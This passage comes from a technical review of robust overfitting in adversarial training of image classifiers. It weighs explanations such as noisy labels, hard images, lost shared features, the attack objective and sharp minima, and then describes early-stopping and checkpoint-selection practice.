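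A more basic objection is also possible: a change of 8/255 rarely alters what a person sees, so the true distribution may barely move for most images. Dong, Liu and Shang answer that small shifts add up because the attack affects every image, so a shift of 0.1 on each is equivalent to at least 10% noisy labels. This is correct, but they assume the size of the shift and acknowledge that the true distribution is unknown for real attacked images.

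### Evidence for memorisation

If mismatched labels cause overfitting, a model should overfit even when the attack no longer adapts to it. Dong, Liu and Shang tested this with 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. They attacked each image once, using an adversarially trained model, and then trained a new Wide ResNet on the fixed set in the ordinary way. With a large perturbation, such as 16/255, the new model clearly overfitted. Training on the unaltered images did not cause overfitting, and neither did training on images with Gaussian noise, even at a noise radius of 80/255.

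This shows that overfitting can occur without constantly changing attacks and that a large perturbation alone is not enough to cause it. It does not isolate the effect of the labels, because adversarial perturbations, unlike random noise, contain patterns that networks associate with particular classes. A network might overfit to those patterns even if people found all the labels accurate. The clearest effect also appeared at twice the usual perturbation limit and with a tenth of the usual training data.

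Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* whether networks can memorise attacked images when the labels carry no information. They replaced every CIFAR-10 label with a random one and trained a large Wide ResNet on the result. With TRADES, which adds a loss on clean images, the network reached nearly 100% accuracy on both clean and attacked training images. With plain PGD training, it failed to learn the labels.

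The training method caused the failure, since the same network had enough capacity to succeed under TRADES. With the plain adversarial loss, small changes in the weights changed the gradients abruptly, which made training unstable. Under TRADES, the network memorised the clean images first and fitted the attacked ones later. Plain training also succeeded when it started with the clean loss and gradually shifted to the adversarial loss. Networks can therefore memorise far worse labels than the mildly mismatched ones in the main explanation.

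Dong, Xu and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to networks memorising one-hot labels on images near the boundary between classes. Their evidence is that robust overfitting did not occur when the perturbation limit was small, and that the difficult images were largely the same in different networks. They trained two networks from different random starting points and ranked all the training images by adversarial loss in each. The Kendall rank correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.85.

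The high correlation shows that difficulty is mostly a property of the images, but not that their labels are wrong. An image of an unusual cat can be consistently hard to classify even though it is obviously a cat. A training experiment provides a stronger argument. With an added penalty that kept each prediction close to its running average, PGD-10 accuracy fell by 1.0 point from the best checkpoint to the final one, compared with 7.7 points without the penalty.

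Memorising wrong labels can also explain why robust accuracy falls while clean accuracy holds up. In *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020), a network learned a simple two-class version of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with some labels deliberately made wrong. Clean and adversarial error both stayed low when the network could not memorise the wrong labels, but adversarial error rose with their share when it could. In another experiment, with random labels, adversarial error rose sharply while clean error grew much more slowly. The labels in these experiments were wrong even for the clean images, so the results support the link between memorisation and lost robustness but not the claim that attacks create label noise.

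*Soften to Defend* looked for signs of memorisation inside the model. One measure it used was the gradient norm, which shows how sharply the training loss changes as the weights change. In an adversarial training run on CIFAR-10, the norm stayed roughly constant until the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, then grew unevenly until the end of training. Earlier studies had found similar growth when many labels were wrong, whereas the norm can fall to zero in ordinary training with clean labels.

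The other sign was label information in the weights. Li and colleagues split the expected cross-entropy into three parts:

expected loss = uncertainty of the true label + mismatch between prediction and truth − label information in the weights.

Because the term for stored label information has a minus sign, a model can lower its training loss by storing labels, without getting closer to the true distribution. The estimated amount of stored information and the gradient norm rose during the same late phase of training.

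The timing fits the explanation, but neither measurement isolates the effect of noisy labels. Gradients can also become steeper because a lower learning rate lets the weights settle into narrower regions of the loss. The information estimate comes from an upper bound that also counts information about the images themselves and depends on Gaussian assumptions. This bound can rise even if the quantity it bounds does not.

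### Robust overfitting as the start of double descent

In ordinary training with many wrong labels, test error sometimes falls, rises and then falls again as training continues. Researchers call this epoch-wise double descent. Rice and colleagues regarded it as separate from robust overfitting because robust test error seemed only to rise after reaching its minimum. Dong, Liu and Shang suspected that earlier runs had been too short for it to fall again.

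They trained Wide ResNets of several sizes on CIFAR-10 with PGD and a constant learning rate. For a relatively large network, robust test error fell, rose as usual, and then began to fall again after 1,000 epochs. For a medium-sized network, it fell and then rose, and for a small one it fell throughout. Ordinary training with noisy labels produces the same three patterns, which indirectly supports the label-noise explanation.

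The second descent also appeared under cyclic and cosine learning-rate schedules, but it did not clearly appear under the stepwise schedule common in adversarial training. Dong, Liu and Shang suggest that the very small learning rate late in a stepwise run delays the second descent. If so, a standard 200-epoch run ends during the temporary rise in error.

This is of little practical help. Training for 1,000 epochs takes five times as much compute as training for 200, and the extra epochs help only if the second descent takes the error below its first low point. Double descent also describes how the error changes without explaining why, and it doesn't predict what happens to confidence.

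### Which training images are responsible

Other researchers have tried to find the cause by removing training images. *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training* (Dong, Liu and Shang, 2021) ranks images by learning stability, the share of epochs in which the model correctly classifies the attacked version of an image. Images with low stability looked ambiguous, and even people could not easily identify the attacked versions. Inspection suggested that these images were not simply mislabelled.

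The researchers split CIFAR-10 into a stable half and an unstable half, with equal numbers from each class, and trained a pre-activation ResNet-18 on each. Adversarial training on the unstable half produced a great deal of robust overfitting, while the stable half produced almost none. In ordinary training, the unstable half gave higher clean accuracy, so the images that help an ordinary classifier seem to harm a robust one.

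They then gradually removed images, starting with the least stable. With PGD training on CIFAR-10, robust overfitting disappeared once about 30% of the images were gone. With TRADES, it took about 50%. Removing the same number of images at random usually left the overfitting in place, so the smaller training set can't explain the result. In PGD training, removing up to 40% of the least stable images lowered the best robust accuracy by less than one point.

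Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) reached an apparently opposite conclusion in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*. They noticed that most training images have a small loss under weak attacks, which cause no robust overfitting, while strong attacks produce a mixture of small and large losses. They therefore trained a pre-activation ResNet-18 at the standard limit and left out images according to their current loss.

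Leaving out small-loss images from the start prevented robust overfitting, but leaving out large-loss images from epoch 100 onwards did not. Among the small-loss images, those whose loss became small only after the learning rate dropped caused most of the harm. Yu and colleagues suggest that the attack becomes too weak for these images as the model grows more robust, and that fitting them damages robustness. They contrast this with the memorisation account, in which, on their reading, large-loss images cause the overfitting.

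The two sets of experiments may partly concern the same images. If the learning rate drops halfway through a run and the model learns an image only after the drop, it classifies that image correctly in at most about half of the epochs, so the image has low stability. The image's loss also becomes small late in the run, which puts it in the group that Yu and colleagues found most harmful. Their result fits Lee and colleagues' finding that accuracy on hard training images began to rise just as robust test accuracy began to fall.

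This only partly resolves the conflict. An image that the model has not learned by epoch 100 should still have a large loss then, so leaving out large-loss images should have stopped the model from memorising it. Images with intermediate losses may have remained and caused the overfitting, but that is a guess. The result is strong evidence against the claim that memorising the hardest images is the main cause, but weaker evidence against the formal label-noise argument, in which the attack can distort the label of any image.

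Leaving out small-loss images also limits confidence, which makes the result harder to interpret. A loss below 0.5 means that the model gives the label a probability above 0.61. If the trainer skips every such image, training on an image doesn't directly push its label's probability beyond that level. The experiment should therefore work even if the real problem were excessive certainty about hard labels and attack strength had nothing to do with it.

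### Losing features that classes share

Wei and colleagues suggest that late training discards useful features that several classes share. For example, cars and trucks both have wheels, which help the model rule out cats and birds but also raise the logit for "truck" when the picture shows a car. With a hard label, any probability on "truck" adds to the loss. Once the loss is low, the model can reduce it further by relying less on wheels and more on features that only cars have.

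To measure this, they calculated how much each feature in the last layer contributes to a class's logit on attacked test images. They averaged these contributions for each class, computed the cosine similarity between every pair of classes, and added up the positive values. The highest possible score with ten classes is 90.

| Training limit | Score at epoch 10 | Score at best checkpoint | Score at last checkpoint | Robust accuracy, best to last |
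|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 16.7 | 25.6 | 9.0 | 47.8% to 42.5% |
| 12/255 | 15.6 | 18.9 | 8.7 | 38.7% to 34.1% |
| 16/255 | 14.4 | 17.5 | 8.4 | 31.3% to 28.1% |

The score rises until the best checkpoint and then falls steeply. Wei and colleagues found the same late fall on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, under an ℓ2 limit and in a small vision transformer. In ordinary training the score was lower and changed little in the later epochs.

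The rows for larger limits show that robust overfitting eases beyond 8/255, with the fall in robust accuracy shrinking from 5.3 points to 3.2. If label noise simply increased with the size of the perturbation, robust overfitting should get worse. Wei and colleagues attribute the smaller fall to the model learning fewer shared features under very strong attacks, which leaves it fewer to lose. Another possibility is that such a model fits the training set less well and therefore memorises less.

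They also analysed a simple linear model with three classes. Each class has one feature of its own and shares one feature with each of the other two. All features have mean μ and standard deviation σ when present. Under attack, a unit of weight on a class's own feature adds an average of μ − 2ε to the margin over the strongest wrong class. A unit of weight on the shared features adds only μ − σ/√π − 2ε, because the strongest wrong class is the one that the shared features happen to separate least from the true class.

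Training therefore drops the shared features at a smaller perturbation limit than the class-specific ones. If μ is 1 and σ is 0.5, the shared features lose their weight at ε = 0.36, while the class-specific ones keep theirs up to 0.5. Wei and colleagues proved that using the shared features would still make correct answers under attack more likely. In the same model, softening the labels preserves the shared features at larger perturbation limits.

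The theory shows how training can keep a model from using a helpful feature, but it compares perturbation limits rather than epochs of one run, so it does not explain why a model would learn shared features and later drop them. The measured scores show that the loss of shared features accompanies robust overfitting, but this loss might be a side effect of the model learning to separate its classes with increasing certainty.

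### An attack that maximises the wrong quantity

*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) attributes the problem to the attack. The attack is meant to make the model misclassify an input, but it maximises the cross-entropy, which can be large even when the model classifies the input correctly.

Suppose there are ten classes and the attacker can choose between two perturbations. The first gives the true class a probability of 0.11, one wrong class 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each, so the prediction is still correct and the cross-entropy loss is 2.2. The second gives the true class 0.49 and one wrong class 0.51, which makes the prediction wrong but the loss only 0.7. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy chooses the first perturbation and misses the adversarial example.

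For the trainer, cross-entropy is a sound objective, because it is (up to a constant factor) an upper limit on the error, and lowering an upper limit keeps the error down. Raising an upper limit does not guarantee more errors. Robey and colleagues therefore give the attacker a different objective, the margin of a wrong class j over the true class y:

M(j) = z(j) − z(y).

The model misclassifies the image if any margin M(j) is positive. The bilevel method from *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* uses an attack called BETA (Best Targeted Attack), which searches for the perturbation that maximises M(j) for each wrong class j and keeps the one with the largest margin. Training then lowers the cross-entropy on the perturbed image as usual. The method's best and last checkpoints performed similarly. On CIFAR-10, BETA needs nine searches per image, compared with one for PGD.

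Robey and colleagues saw no robust overfitting in their CIFAR-10 runs with BETA, and conclude that the usual attack objective causes it. The result is important because BETA still trains with cross-entropy on hard labels, so it should overfit too if memorising hard labels always led to robust overfitting. BETA might avoid it because its attacks are harder to fit, in which case accuracy on attacked training images would rise more slowly than in a PGD run.

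The proposed cause does not explain the timing very well. Cross-entropy can be written in terms of the margins as

−log p(y) = log(1 + Σⱼ exp(M(j))), summed over the wrong classes.

When one wrong class has a much larger margin than the others, it dominates the sum, and maximising the cross-entropy is nearly the same as maximising the largest margin. The two objectives differ most when the model spreads its probability over many classes. As predictions become more concentrated late in training, the mismatch should usually shrink, yet this is when robust accuracy falls. With only two classes there is a single margin and no mismatch, so if a two-class training run still showed robust overfitting, the attack's objective could not be the only cause.

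### Which explanations predict rising confidence

| Explanation | Rising confidence | Falling robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised hard labels | Predicted directly | Predicted if memorising damages predictions on new images |
| Low-quality images | Not predicted without hard labels | Predicted |
| Small-loss images | Predicted on training images, because a small loss means a high probability for the label | Supported by the removal experiments |
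| Loss of shared features | Predicted on training images, because other classes get lower logits | Predicted |
| Wrong objective for the attack | Not predicted | Predicted, but not its timing |

The explanations that predict rising confidence do so most clearly for training images, but rising confidence in wrong answers on test images is more harmful. Memorisation could cause this if the model lowers its training loss partly by enlarging its logits in general, since all images pass through the same weights. The loss of shared features could also cause it, because there would be less competing evidence when an attacked image triggers a feature specific to the wrong class. Neither argument gives the size of the effect.

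Hard labels are also unlikely to explain all of the miscalibration. In *Soften to Defend*, Li and colleagues replaced them with softer labels and greatly reduced robust overfitting, but they acknowledge that their model was still not well calibrated.

Robust overfitting and rising confidence may have different causes, or high confidence may itself reduce robust accuracy. Zhang and colleagues tested the second possibility by training on less certain adversarial examples. BETA offers another test, because it reportedly stops the fall in accuracy without changing the labels. If confidence on attacked test images still rose late in a BETA run, rising confidence would not be enough to cause robust overfitting. If confidence stayed level instead, hard labels alone would not be enough to cause overconfidence.

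## Testing the link with sharp minima

Noisy labels, difficult images and the attack's objective may cause robust overfitting, but so may the point where the weights settle. Late in adversarial training, a slight change to the weights raises the robust loss much more than it did earlier, which means the model has moved into a sharp minimum. If sharpness causes robust overfitting, methods that keep the minimum flat should prevent it. Sharpness and robust loss are strongly correlated, but probably partly because the usual flatness measure also depends on confidence.

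### Why a sharp minimum might generalise badly

The training loss and the test loss are different functions of the weights, because they use different images. Weights that minimise the training loss are therefore usually a little way from the minimum of the test loss. Along one direction in weight space, the test loss near its minimum is roughly

test loss ≈ lowest test loss + ½ · h · s²,

where h is the curvature and s is the distance between the two minima. If s is 0.1, the extra test loss is 0.005 for a curvature of 1 and 0.5 for a curvature of 100. This argument assumes that the training and test losses have similar shapes and that the distance s is about the same for flat and sharp minima, which may not be true.

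Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, gave a more formal argument based on a PAC-Bayes bound, a type of guarantee for models whose weights contain random noise. With probability at least 1 − δ,

robust test error with noise ≤ robust training error + average rise in that error caused by the noise + 4√((KL + ln(2n/δ)) / n).

Here n is the number of training images, and KL measures how far the noisy trained weights are from a distribution chosen before training. The middle term is small at a flat minimum. Wu and colleagues scale the noise with the size of the weights, which makes the last term constant, so the gap between training and test error depends mainly on flatness.

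For a real network, this constant is very large. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights. If the noise vector is half as long as the weight vector, KL is about 22 million, and with 50,000 training images the last term is more than 80. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing, and smaller noise makes it looser. The case for flat minima therefore depends on experiments.

### Two measures of flatness under attack

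Stutz and colleagues measured how much the robust loss rises when the weights change from θ to θ + ν:

average-case = E_ν [ max_δ L(f(x + δ; θ + ν), y) ] − max_δ L(f(x + δ; θ), y)

worst-case = max_ν [ max_δ L(f(x + δ; θ + ν), y) ] − max_δ L(f(x + δ; θ), y)

Both measures are averages over test images. The average-case measure uses random changes to the weights, and the worst-case measure uses the most harmful change found by a search. A low value means a flat minimum. Subtracting the original robust loss ensures that a model doesn't count as sharp merely because its loss was already high.

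The permitted changes depend on the size of each layer's weights:

‖ν(l)‖₂ ≤ ξ · ‖θ(l)‖₂ for every layer l.

For the average-case measure, ξ is 0.5, so the random change to a layer whose weight vector has length 10 can have length up to 5. A much smaller change is enough when its direction is harmful. The main paper gives ξ as 0.00075 for the worst-case measure, but Stutz, Hein and Schiele, in *Supplementary Material for Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, give 0.003 for the tabulated values. The tables must use 0.003, since plots for 0.00075 show values of at most about 0.4, while the tabulated values reach 16.

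In both formulas, the maximum over δ comes after the change to the weights, so each changed model needs a new attack. Reusing images attacked with the original weights would underestimate the loss and make the minimum look flatter than it is. According to Wu and colleagues, two earlier studies failed to find a link between sharpness and robust generalisation because they reused adversarial images in this way.

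To compute the average-case measure, Stutz and colleagues drew ten random weight changes for each batch of 128 test images and ran a 20-step PGD attack after each change. For the worst-case measure, they updated the weight change and the image perturbations together for 20 steps and kept the worst result from ten random starts. The worst-case measure varies considerably between training runs. Retraining the plain model changed it from 6.49 to 5.1.

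### Why Hessian eigenvalues mislead

A common alternative is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. This eigenvalue gives the curvature in the most sharply curved direction, but it can change even when the model's predictions do not.

In a ResNet, a batch normalisation layer follows each convolution and rescales its output to a standard range. Doubling all the convolution weights therefore leaves the predictions essentially unchanged. But a step of fixed length is then half as large relative to the weights, so the curvature of the loss falls to a quarter. In general, multiplying these weights by c divides the curvature by c².

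Stutz and colleagues tested this on their plain adversarially trained ResNet-18. The table also shows their own measures, in which the permitted change grows with the size of the weights.

| Convolution weights | Largest Hessian eigenvalue | Average-case measure | Worst-case measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | 7,936 | 1.36 | 6.50 |
| Unchanged | 1,990 | 1.21 | 6.48 |
| Doubled | 505 | 1.27 | 6.49 |

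The eigenvalue changes by a factor of almost 16 between the first and last rows, although all three models have the same robust error. The small differences in the other two columns come from randomness in the calculation.

The largest eigenvalue is just as unreliable for comparing training methods. Entropy-SGD is an optimiser designed to find flat regions, but a model trained with it had an eigenvalue of 5,773, nearly three times that of the plain model. Its robust error was nevertheless lower (58.6% against 62.8%). Within a single run, the eigenvalue rose during robust overfitting, so it can be useful for following one model over time.

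### What the flatness experiments found

In the plain run of Stutz and colleagues, both measures began to rise along with the robust test loss at about epoch 60. Early stopping also gave a flatter model for every method whose robustness it improved. Wu and colleagues had earlier seen the same pattern in plots of the robust loss along random directions. In their main run, robust test accuracy peaked at epoch 103, and the minimum became sharper as the gap between robust training and test accuracy widened.

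When Wu and colleagues changed the learning-rate schedule, the minimum still became sharper at about the time the gap began to widen. This happened after about epoch 120 with a cosine schedule and after about epoch 175 with one that raised and then lowered the rate. The link also held for two other architectures, for SVHN and CIFAR-100, and under an ℓ2 limit. However, in the main run they plotted the loss only every 20 epochs, too rarely to show whether sharpness or overfitting came first.

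Stutz and colleagues then compared final models across many training methods and settings. The average-case measure had a correlation of 0.85 with robust test loss. The worst-case measure had a correlation of only 0.54, perhaps because it depends more on the choice of ξ and varies more between runs. Flatness has to be measured on the robust loss, since the average-case flatness of the clean loss correlated only 0.27 with robust loss.

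The following rows show both the trend and some exceptions. Robust error is under AutoAttack and robust loss under PGD.

| Training method | Robust test error | Robust test loss | Average-case measure | Worst-case measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, constant learning rate | 62.9% | 1.92 | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Plain | 62.8% | 3.91 | 1.21 | 6.48 |
| Label smoothing | 61.2% | 2.12 | 0.65 | 2.72 |
| Weak adversarial weight perturbation (ξ = 0.001) | 58.7% | 2.71 | 1.44 | 13.82 |
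| Entropy-SGD | 58.6% | 1.59 | 0.28 | 1.80 |
| TRADES | 56.7% | 1.74 | 0.57 | 2.25 |
| Adversarial weight perturbation (ξ = 0.01) | 54.3% | 1.31 | 0.35 | 2.68 |
| AutoAugment (strong image alterations) | 54.0% | 1.30 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Additional unlabelled images | 48.9% | 1.18 | 0.32 | 1.20 |

The models with the lowest robust error are all fairly flat on average, but flatness does not reliably rank models by robust error. For example, AutoAugment is less flat than Entropy-SGD on the average-case measure, but its robust error is almost 5 points lower.

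### Adversarial weight perturbation

Correlations can't show whether a flatter minimum improves robustness, so it helps to look at a method that flattens the minimum deliberately. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which Wu and colleagues introduced, attacks the weights as well as the images. For each batch, the trainer does the following:

1. Attack the images with PGD-10, using the current weights θ.
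2. Keep these attacked images fixed and find a weight change v that raises their average loss. One gradient step is enough. In each layer, v can be at most γ times as long as the layer's weight vector.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at the changed weights θ + v.
4. Remove v and use this gradient to update the original weights.

The update is therefore

θ ← θ − η · ∇L(θ + v),

where η is the learning rate. Ordinary adversarial training would use the gradient at θ. Because AWP uses the gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher, the weights move towards regions in which such points also have a low loss. All images in a batch share the same weight change, whereas each image has its own pixel perturbation.

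The extra gradient adds only about 8% to the training time because PGD-10 already needs ten gradients per batch. The table shows robust test accuracy under 20-step PGD at the standard ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, averaged over five runs of a pre-activation ResNet-18.

| Dataset | Plain, best | Plain, final | AWP, best | AWP, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 53.4% | 44.5% | 59.1% | 55.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 52.8% | 44.4% | 55.4% | 54.7% |
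| CIFAR-100 | 27.2% | 20.8% | 30.7% | 30.3% |

On CIFAR-10, AWP raised robust accuracy by 10.3 points at the final checkpoint but only 2.6 points at the best one. About three quarters of the final gain therefore came from preventing the late decline, which early stopping can also do. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) likewise attributes most of AWP's benefit to less robust overfitting. The gain at the best checkpoint also appeared under AutoAttack, where AWP raised the robust accuracy of a Wide ResNet from 52.6% to 54.0%, and from 53.1% to 56.2% with the TRADES objective. In the CIFAR-10 runs with the smaller network, AWP lowered clean accuracy at the best checkpoint from 85.6% to 82.0%.

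In Stutz and colleagues' experiments, AWP reduced the final robust error from 62.8% to 54.3% and the average-case measure from 1.21 to 0.35. Early stopping would have reduced the plain model's error to 54.6% and the AWP model's to 53.6%. This one-percentage-point difference is about 10 of the 1,000 test images, which is too few to confirm that AWP improves the best checkpoint.

### Does flatness cause the improvement?

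AWP raises robust training error as well as finding flatter minima. In the runs of Stutz and colleagues, the plain model misclassified 10.7% of attacked training images, and the AWP model misclassified 43.1%. AWP might therefore work simply by preventing the model from memorising the training set. AutoAugment, which does not explicitly look for flat minima, had a similar robust training error of 47.9% and almost the same robust test error as AWP.

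Wu and colleagues came closer to separating the two effects by replacing the harmful weight changes with random ones. The random changes had to be about as large as the weights themselves to make the minimum look as flat as AWP did with γ at 0.005. Changes of that size made the network hard to train and reduced robust accuracy on both training and test images. Two models can therefore look about equally flat but differ greatly in robustness. Wu and colleagues also found that an early-stopped model was flatter than models trained with TRADES or MART, but not the most robust. They conclude that a flat minimum helps only if the model also fits the training data well enough.

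The constant learning-rate run in the table above supports the same conclusion. Its average-case measure was about a third of the plain model's and its worst-case measure about a seventh, yet its robust error was essentially the same. It misclassified 37.8% of attacked training images, so it may be flat only because its training was incomplete.

The weak AWP run, by contrast, ended in a sharper minimum than the plain run by both measures, with a worst-case value more than twice as high, but its robust error was 4 points lower. This is a single run, and the measures are noisy, but the result is hard to explain if AWP works only by flattening the final minimum.

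Ordinary training also casts doubt on the idea that sharpness alone is enough to cause robust overfitting. In *Going Further*, Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023) trained a ResNet-50 on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and used the Hessian to track sharpness, which fell abruptly when the learning rate dropped and then slowly rose again. Clean accuracy rarely falls much late in ordinary training, so a minimum can sharpen without the damage seen in adversarial training. The comparison is only rough because Hessian values depend on the scale of the weights.

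### How confidence inflates measured sharpness

Label smoothing, which moves some of each label's probability to the other classes, nearly halved the average-case measure, from 1.21 to 0.65. Yet robust error fell only from 62.8% to 61.2%, a difference of about 16 test images. The measure probably fell much more than the error because it falls when the model is less confident in its mistakes, and label smoothing reduced that confidence.

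Suppose a model with two classes misclassifies an attacked image. The loss is log(1 + exp(M)), where M is again the margin of the wrong class over the true one. When M is large, the loss is close to M. Now suppose a small change to the weights raises M from 4 to 5. The table shows the effect of halving or doubling all the logits.

| Logits | Margin, before and after the weight change | Confidence in the wrong class before the change | Loss, before and after | Rise in loss |
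|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | 2 to 2.5 | 0.88 | 2.13 to 2.58 | 0.45 |
| Original | 4 to 5 | 0.98 | 4.02 to 5.01 | 0.99 |
| Doubled | 8 to 10 | 0.9997 | 8.00 to 10.00 | 2.00 |

The image is misclassified in every row, before and after the change, so the robust error is the same. But the flatness measure records the rise in loss, which roughly doubles each time the logits double.

The layer-wise limit on weight changes does not remove this effect. Multiplying the weights and biases of the last layer by c multiplies every logit by c. The permitted changes to that layer become c times as large too, so every permitted change to the original model has a counterpart in the scaled model that produces c times the logits. The limit corrects for rescalings that leave the probabilities unchanged, such as doubling the convolution weights, but scaling the last layer changes the probabilities.

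The effect of higher confidence on measured sharpness depends on whether the model is right. If a weight change moves the margin of a correctly classified image from −4 to −3, the loss rises by 0.030. With doubled logits it rises by only 0.002, so a confident correct prediction makes the minimum look flatter. But if the weight change turns a correct prediction into a wrong one, moving the margin from −1 to 1, the loss rises by 1, or by 2 with doubled logits. The plain model misclassified 61% of test images under PGD, so higher confidence would increase the measured sharpness for most test images.

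The published averages fit this account. Label smoothing reduced both the robust test loss (from 3.91 to 2.12) and the average-case measure by 46%, so the measure stayed at about 0.31 times the robust loss. Lower confidence in wrong answers would produce this result, because the loss on a confident mistake and how much that loss rises when the weights change both scale with the logits.

Stutz and colleagues found a more extreme example among eight early-stopped models from the RobustBench leaderboard. The flattest by the average-case measure had a value of only 0.08. Its clean test loss was 1.84, even though it misclassified just 14.9% of clean images, and its robust loss was barely higher at 1.98. A uniform guess would have a loss of 2.3, so this model must have been unusually unconfident. Another model had an average-case value of 0.70, almost nine times as high, but a lower robust error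 (40.8% against 45.8%).

The claim that confidence explains part of the measured sharpness is an inference from the formula and the published averages. Stutz and colleagues did not compare models at equal confidence. Confidence can't explain all the differences, because the ratio of the average-case measure to robust loss varies across methods. It is about 0.18 for Entropy-SGD and 0.53 for the weak AWP run. Still, the correlation of 0.85 probably overstates the link between flatness and correct predictions, because confident mistakes raise both the measure and the robust loss.

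A direct test would use temperature scaling to give all models the same average logit variance on attacked test images, then measure flatness again. If the plain and label-smoothed models then had similar flatness, confidence would explain most of the original difference between them.

### Does sharpness predict generalisation?

A similar correction has already changed results for ordinary training. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) compared ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 with and without logit normalisation, which brings the logits of different models to a common scale. For the smallest weight changes, normalisation moved the correlation between sharpness and generalisation from −0.37 to 0.18 when the changes were random and from −0.36 to 0.19 when they were worst-case. For the largest changes, the correlation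 became more negative, moving from −0.31 to −0.43 for random changes and from −0.17 to −0.52 for worst-case changes. Whether sharpness seems to help or harm generalisation therefore depends on whether the logits are normalised and how far the weights move.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) ran the largest test for adversarial training in *Fantastic Robustness Measures*. They trained 1,344 models on CIFAR-10, varying eight choices such as architecture, training method, batch size and early stopping. They ranked the models by each measure and by the gap between robust training and test accuracy. Most flatness measures correlated little with this gap. The average-case measure of Stutz and colleagues had a rank correlation of −0.36, so sharper models tended to have smaller gaps.

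A small gap does not mean that a model is robust, so this result need not contradict the earlier findings. Kim and colleagues included models trained without attacks, which get almost every attacked image wrong in both the training and test sets and so have a gap close to zero. When they kept only models with an average robust training loss of at most 1.5, the correlation weakened to −0.15. Across all the models, the same measure had a correlation of −0.42 with robust test accuracy, so sharper models tended to be less accurate under attack, as Stutz and colleagues had found.

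Confidence may explain some of the remaining disagreement, though neither group tested this. Kim and colleagues measured flatness on training images, while Stutz and colleagues mainly used test images. A model that has memorised its training set gives confident correct answers on those images, which make the loss look flat under small weight changes, but its confident mistakes on test images make the loss look sharp. This explanation would also fit Kim and colleagues' finding that, among models trained without early stopping that had a low robust training loss, those with low measured sharpness had large gaps.

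Such measures are also in doubt outside adversarial training. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) tested 24 measures on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and found none reliable in every setting. *Position* (2025) argues that many measures are still fragile. A network's test performance usually changes little after modest changes to its size, optimiser or stopping point, so a measure that captures the cause of good performance should be similarly stable. The paper recommends checking for this stability before relying on a measure, and using measures unaffected by changes that leave the network's behaviour the same.

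A lower flatness value is therefore not enough reason to prefer one robust model checkpoint or training method over another. AWP is worth trying because it improved robust accuracy under AutoAttack, whether or not flatness is the reason. A comparison that relies partly on flatness to support a new method should also report confidence on wrong predictions and measure flatness at a common logit scale.

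## Choosing when to stop and which weights to keep

Robust accuracy on held-out images, unlike a flatness value, is usually enough to decide which checkpoint to keep. Choosing a checkpoint by this accuracy is called early stopping, and it recovers most of the accuracy lost to robust overfitting. Averaging the weights over many training steps often adds another percentage point or two, and sometimes more when the training images are varied enough.

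### The early-stopping procedure

1. Set aside some images before training, and never train on them.
2. At regular intervals, freeze the weights and attack these images afresh.
3. Save the weights whenever robust accuracy on the held-out images is the highest so far.
4. After training, load the saved weights and test them once, on the test set, with a stronger attack.

Early stopping doesn't require training to end when robust accuracy peaks. Continuing uses more compute, but it keeps the trainer from mistaking a brief dip for the start of the decline.

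Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and trained a pre-activation ResNet-18 on the rest. The checkpoint they chose with the held-out images had a robust test error of 46.9%. The lowest robust test error of any checkpoint was 46.7%, so choosing without looking at the test set raised the error by only 0.2 percentage points.

**Attack strength.** The attack used to choose a checkpoint only has to rank the checkpoints of one run, so it can be weaker than the one in the final test. Stutz and colleagues used 7-step PGD with five random restarts. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) used 40 steps on 1,024 images. That takes about 41,000 gradient computations, compared with about 550,000 for a training epoch with PGD-10, so it adds roughly 7% to the computation of each epoch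 that includes it.

Choosing a checkpoint by its accuracy under a weak attack can occasionally select the wrong one. *Adversarial Training with Stochastic Weight Average* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2021) reports an example from ordinary PGD training on SVHN. The best checkpoint reached 67.4% robust accuracy under PGD-10, but the average over five adjacent epochs was only 57.4%, and with 20 attack steps the best result fell to 58.5%. The 10-step attack probably happened to work badly at the selected epoch. On CIFAR-10, increasing the attack from 10 to 20 steps lowered accuracy by only 0.25 points. Retesting the top few checkpoints with more steps takes little compute and helps protect against such spikes.

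The best checkpoint usually comes soon after a cut in the learning rate, but which cut varies. In the main run of Rice and colleagues, it came shortly after the first cut. Gowal and colleagues cut the rate at the same points in training, but their best checkpoint came shortly after the second. A trainer therefore can't fix the stopping epoch in advance. Testing checkpoints every five epochs, as Stutz and colleagues did, is enough for most of the run, but testing every epoch is worthwhile just after each cut.

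When two checkpoints are tested on the same held-out images, the difference in their accuracy depends only on the images that one classifies correctly and the other doesn't. If these make up a share d of n images, the standard error of the difference is about √(d/n). *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) compared three snapshots of one run on 10,000 test images. On average, each snapshot made 888 errors that neither of the others made, so two snapshots disagreed on at least about 18% of the images. At that rate, the standard error is at least 1.3 percentage points with 1,000 held-out images and at least 1.9 with 500. Checkpoints from neighbouring epochs probably disagree less, which would make the standard error smaller.

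A larger held-out set would make the ranking of checkpoints more reliable but leave fewer images for training. Stutz and colleagues avoided shrinking the training set by taking their held-out images from the test set and excluding those images from the final evaluation.

### The bias from selecting on test data

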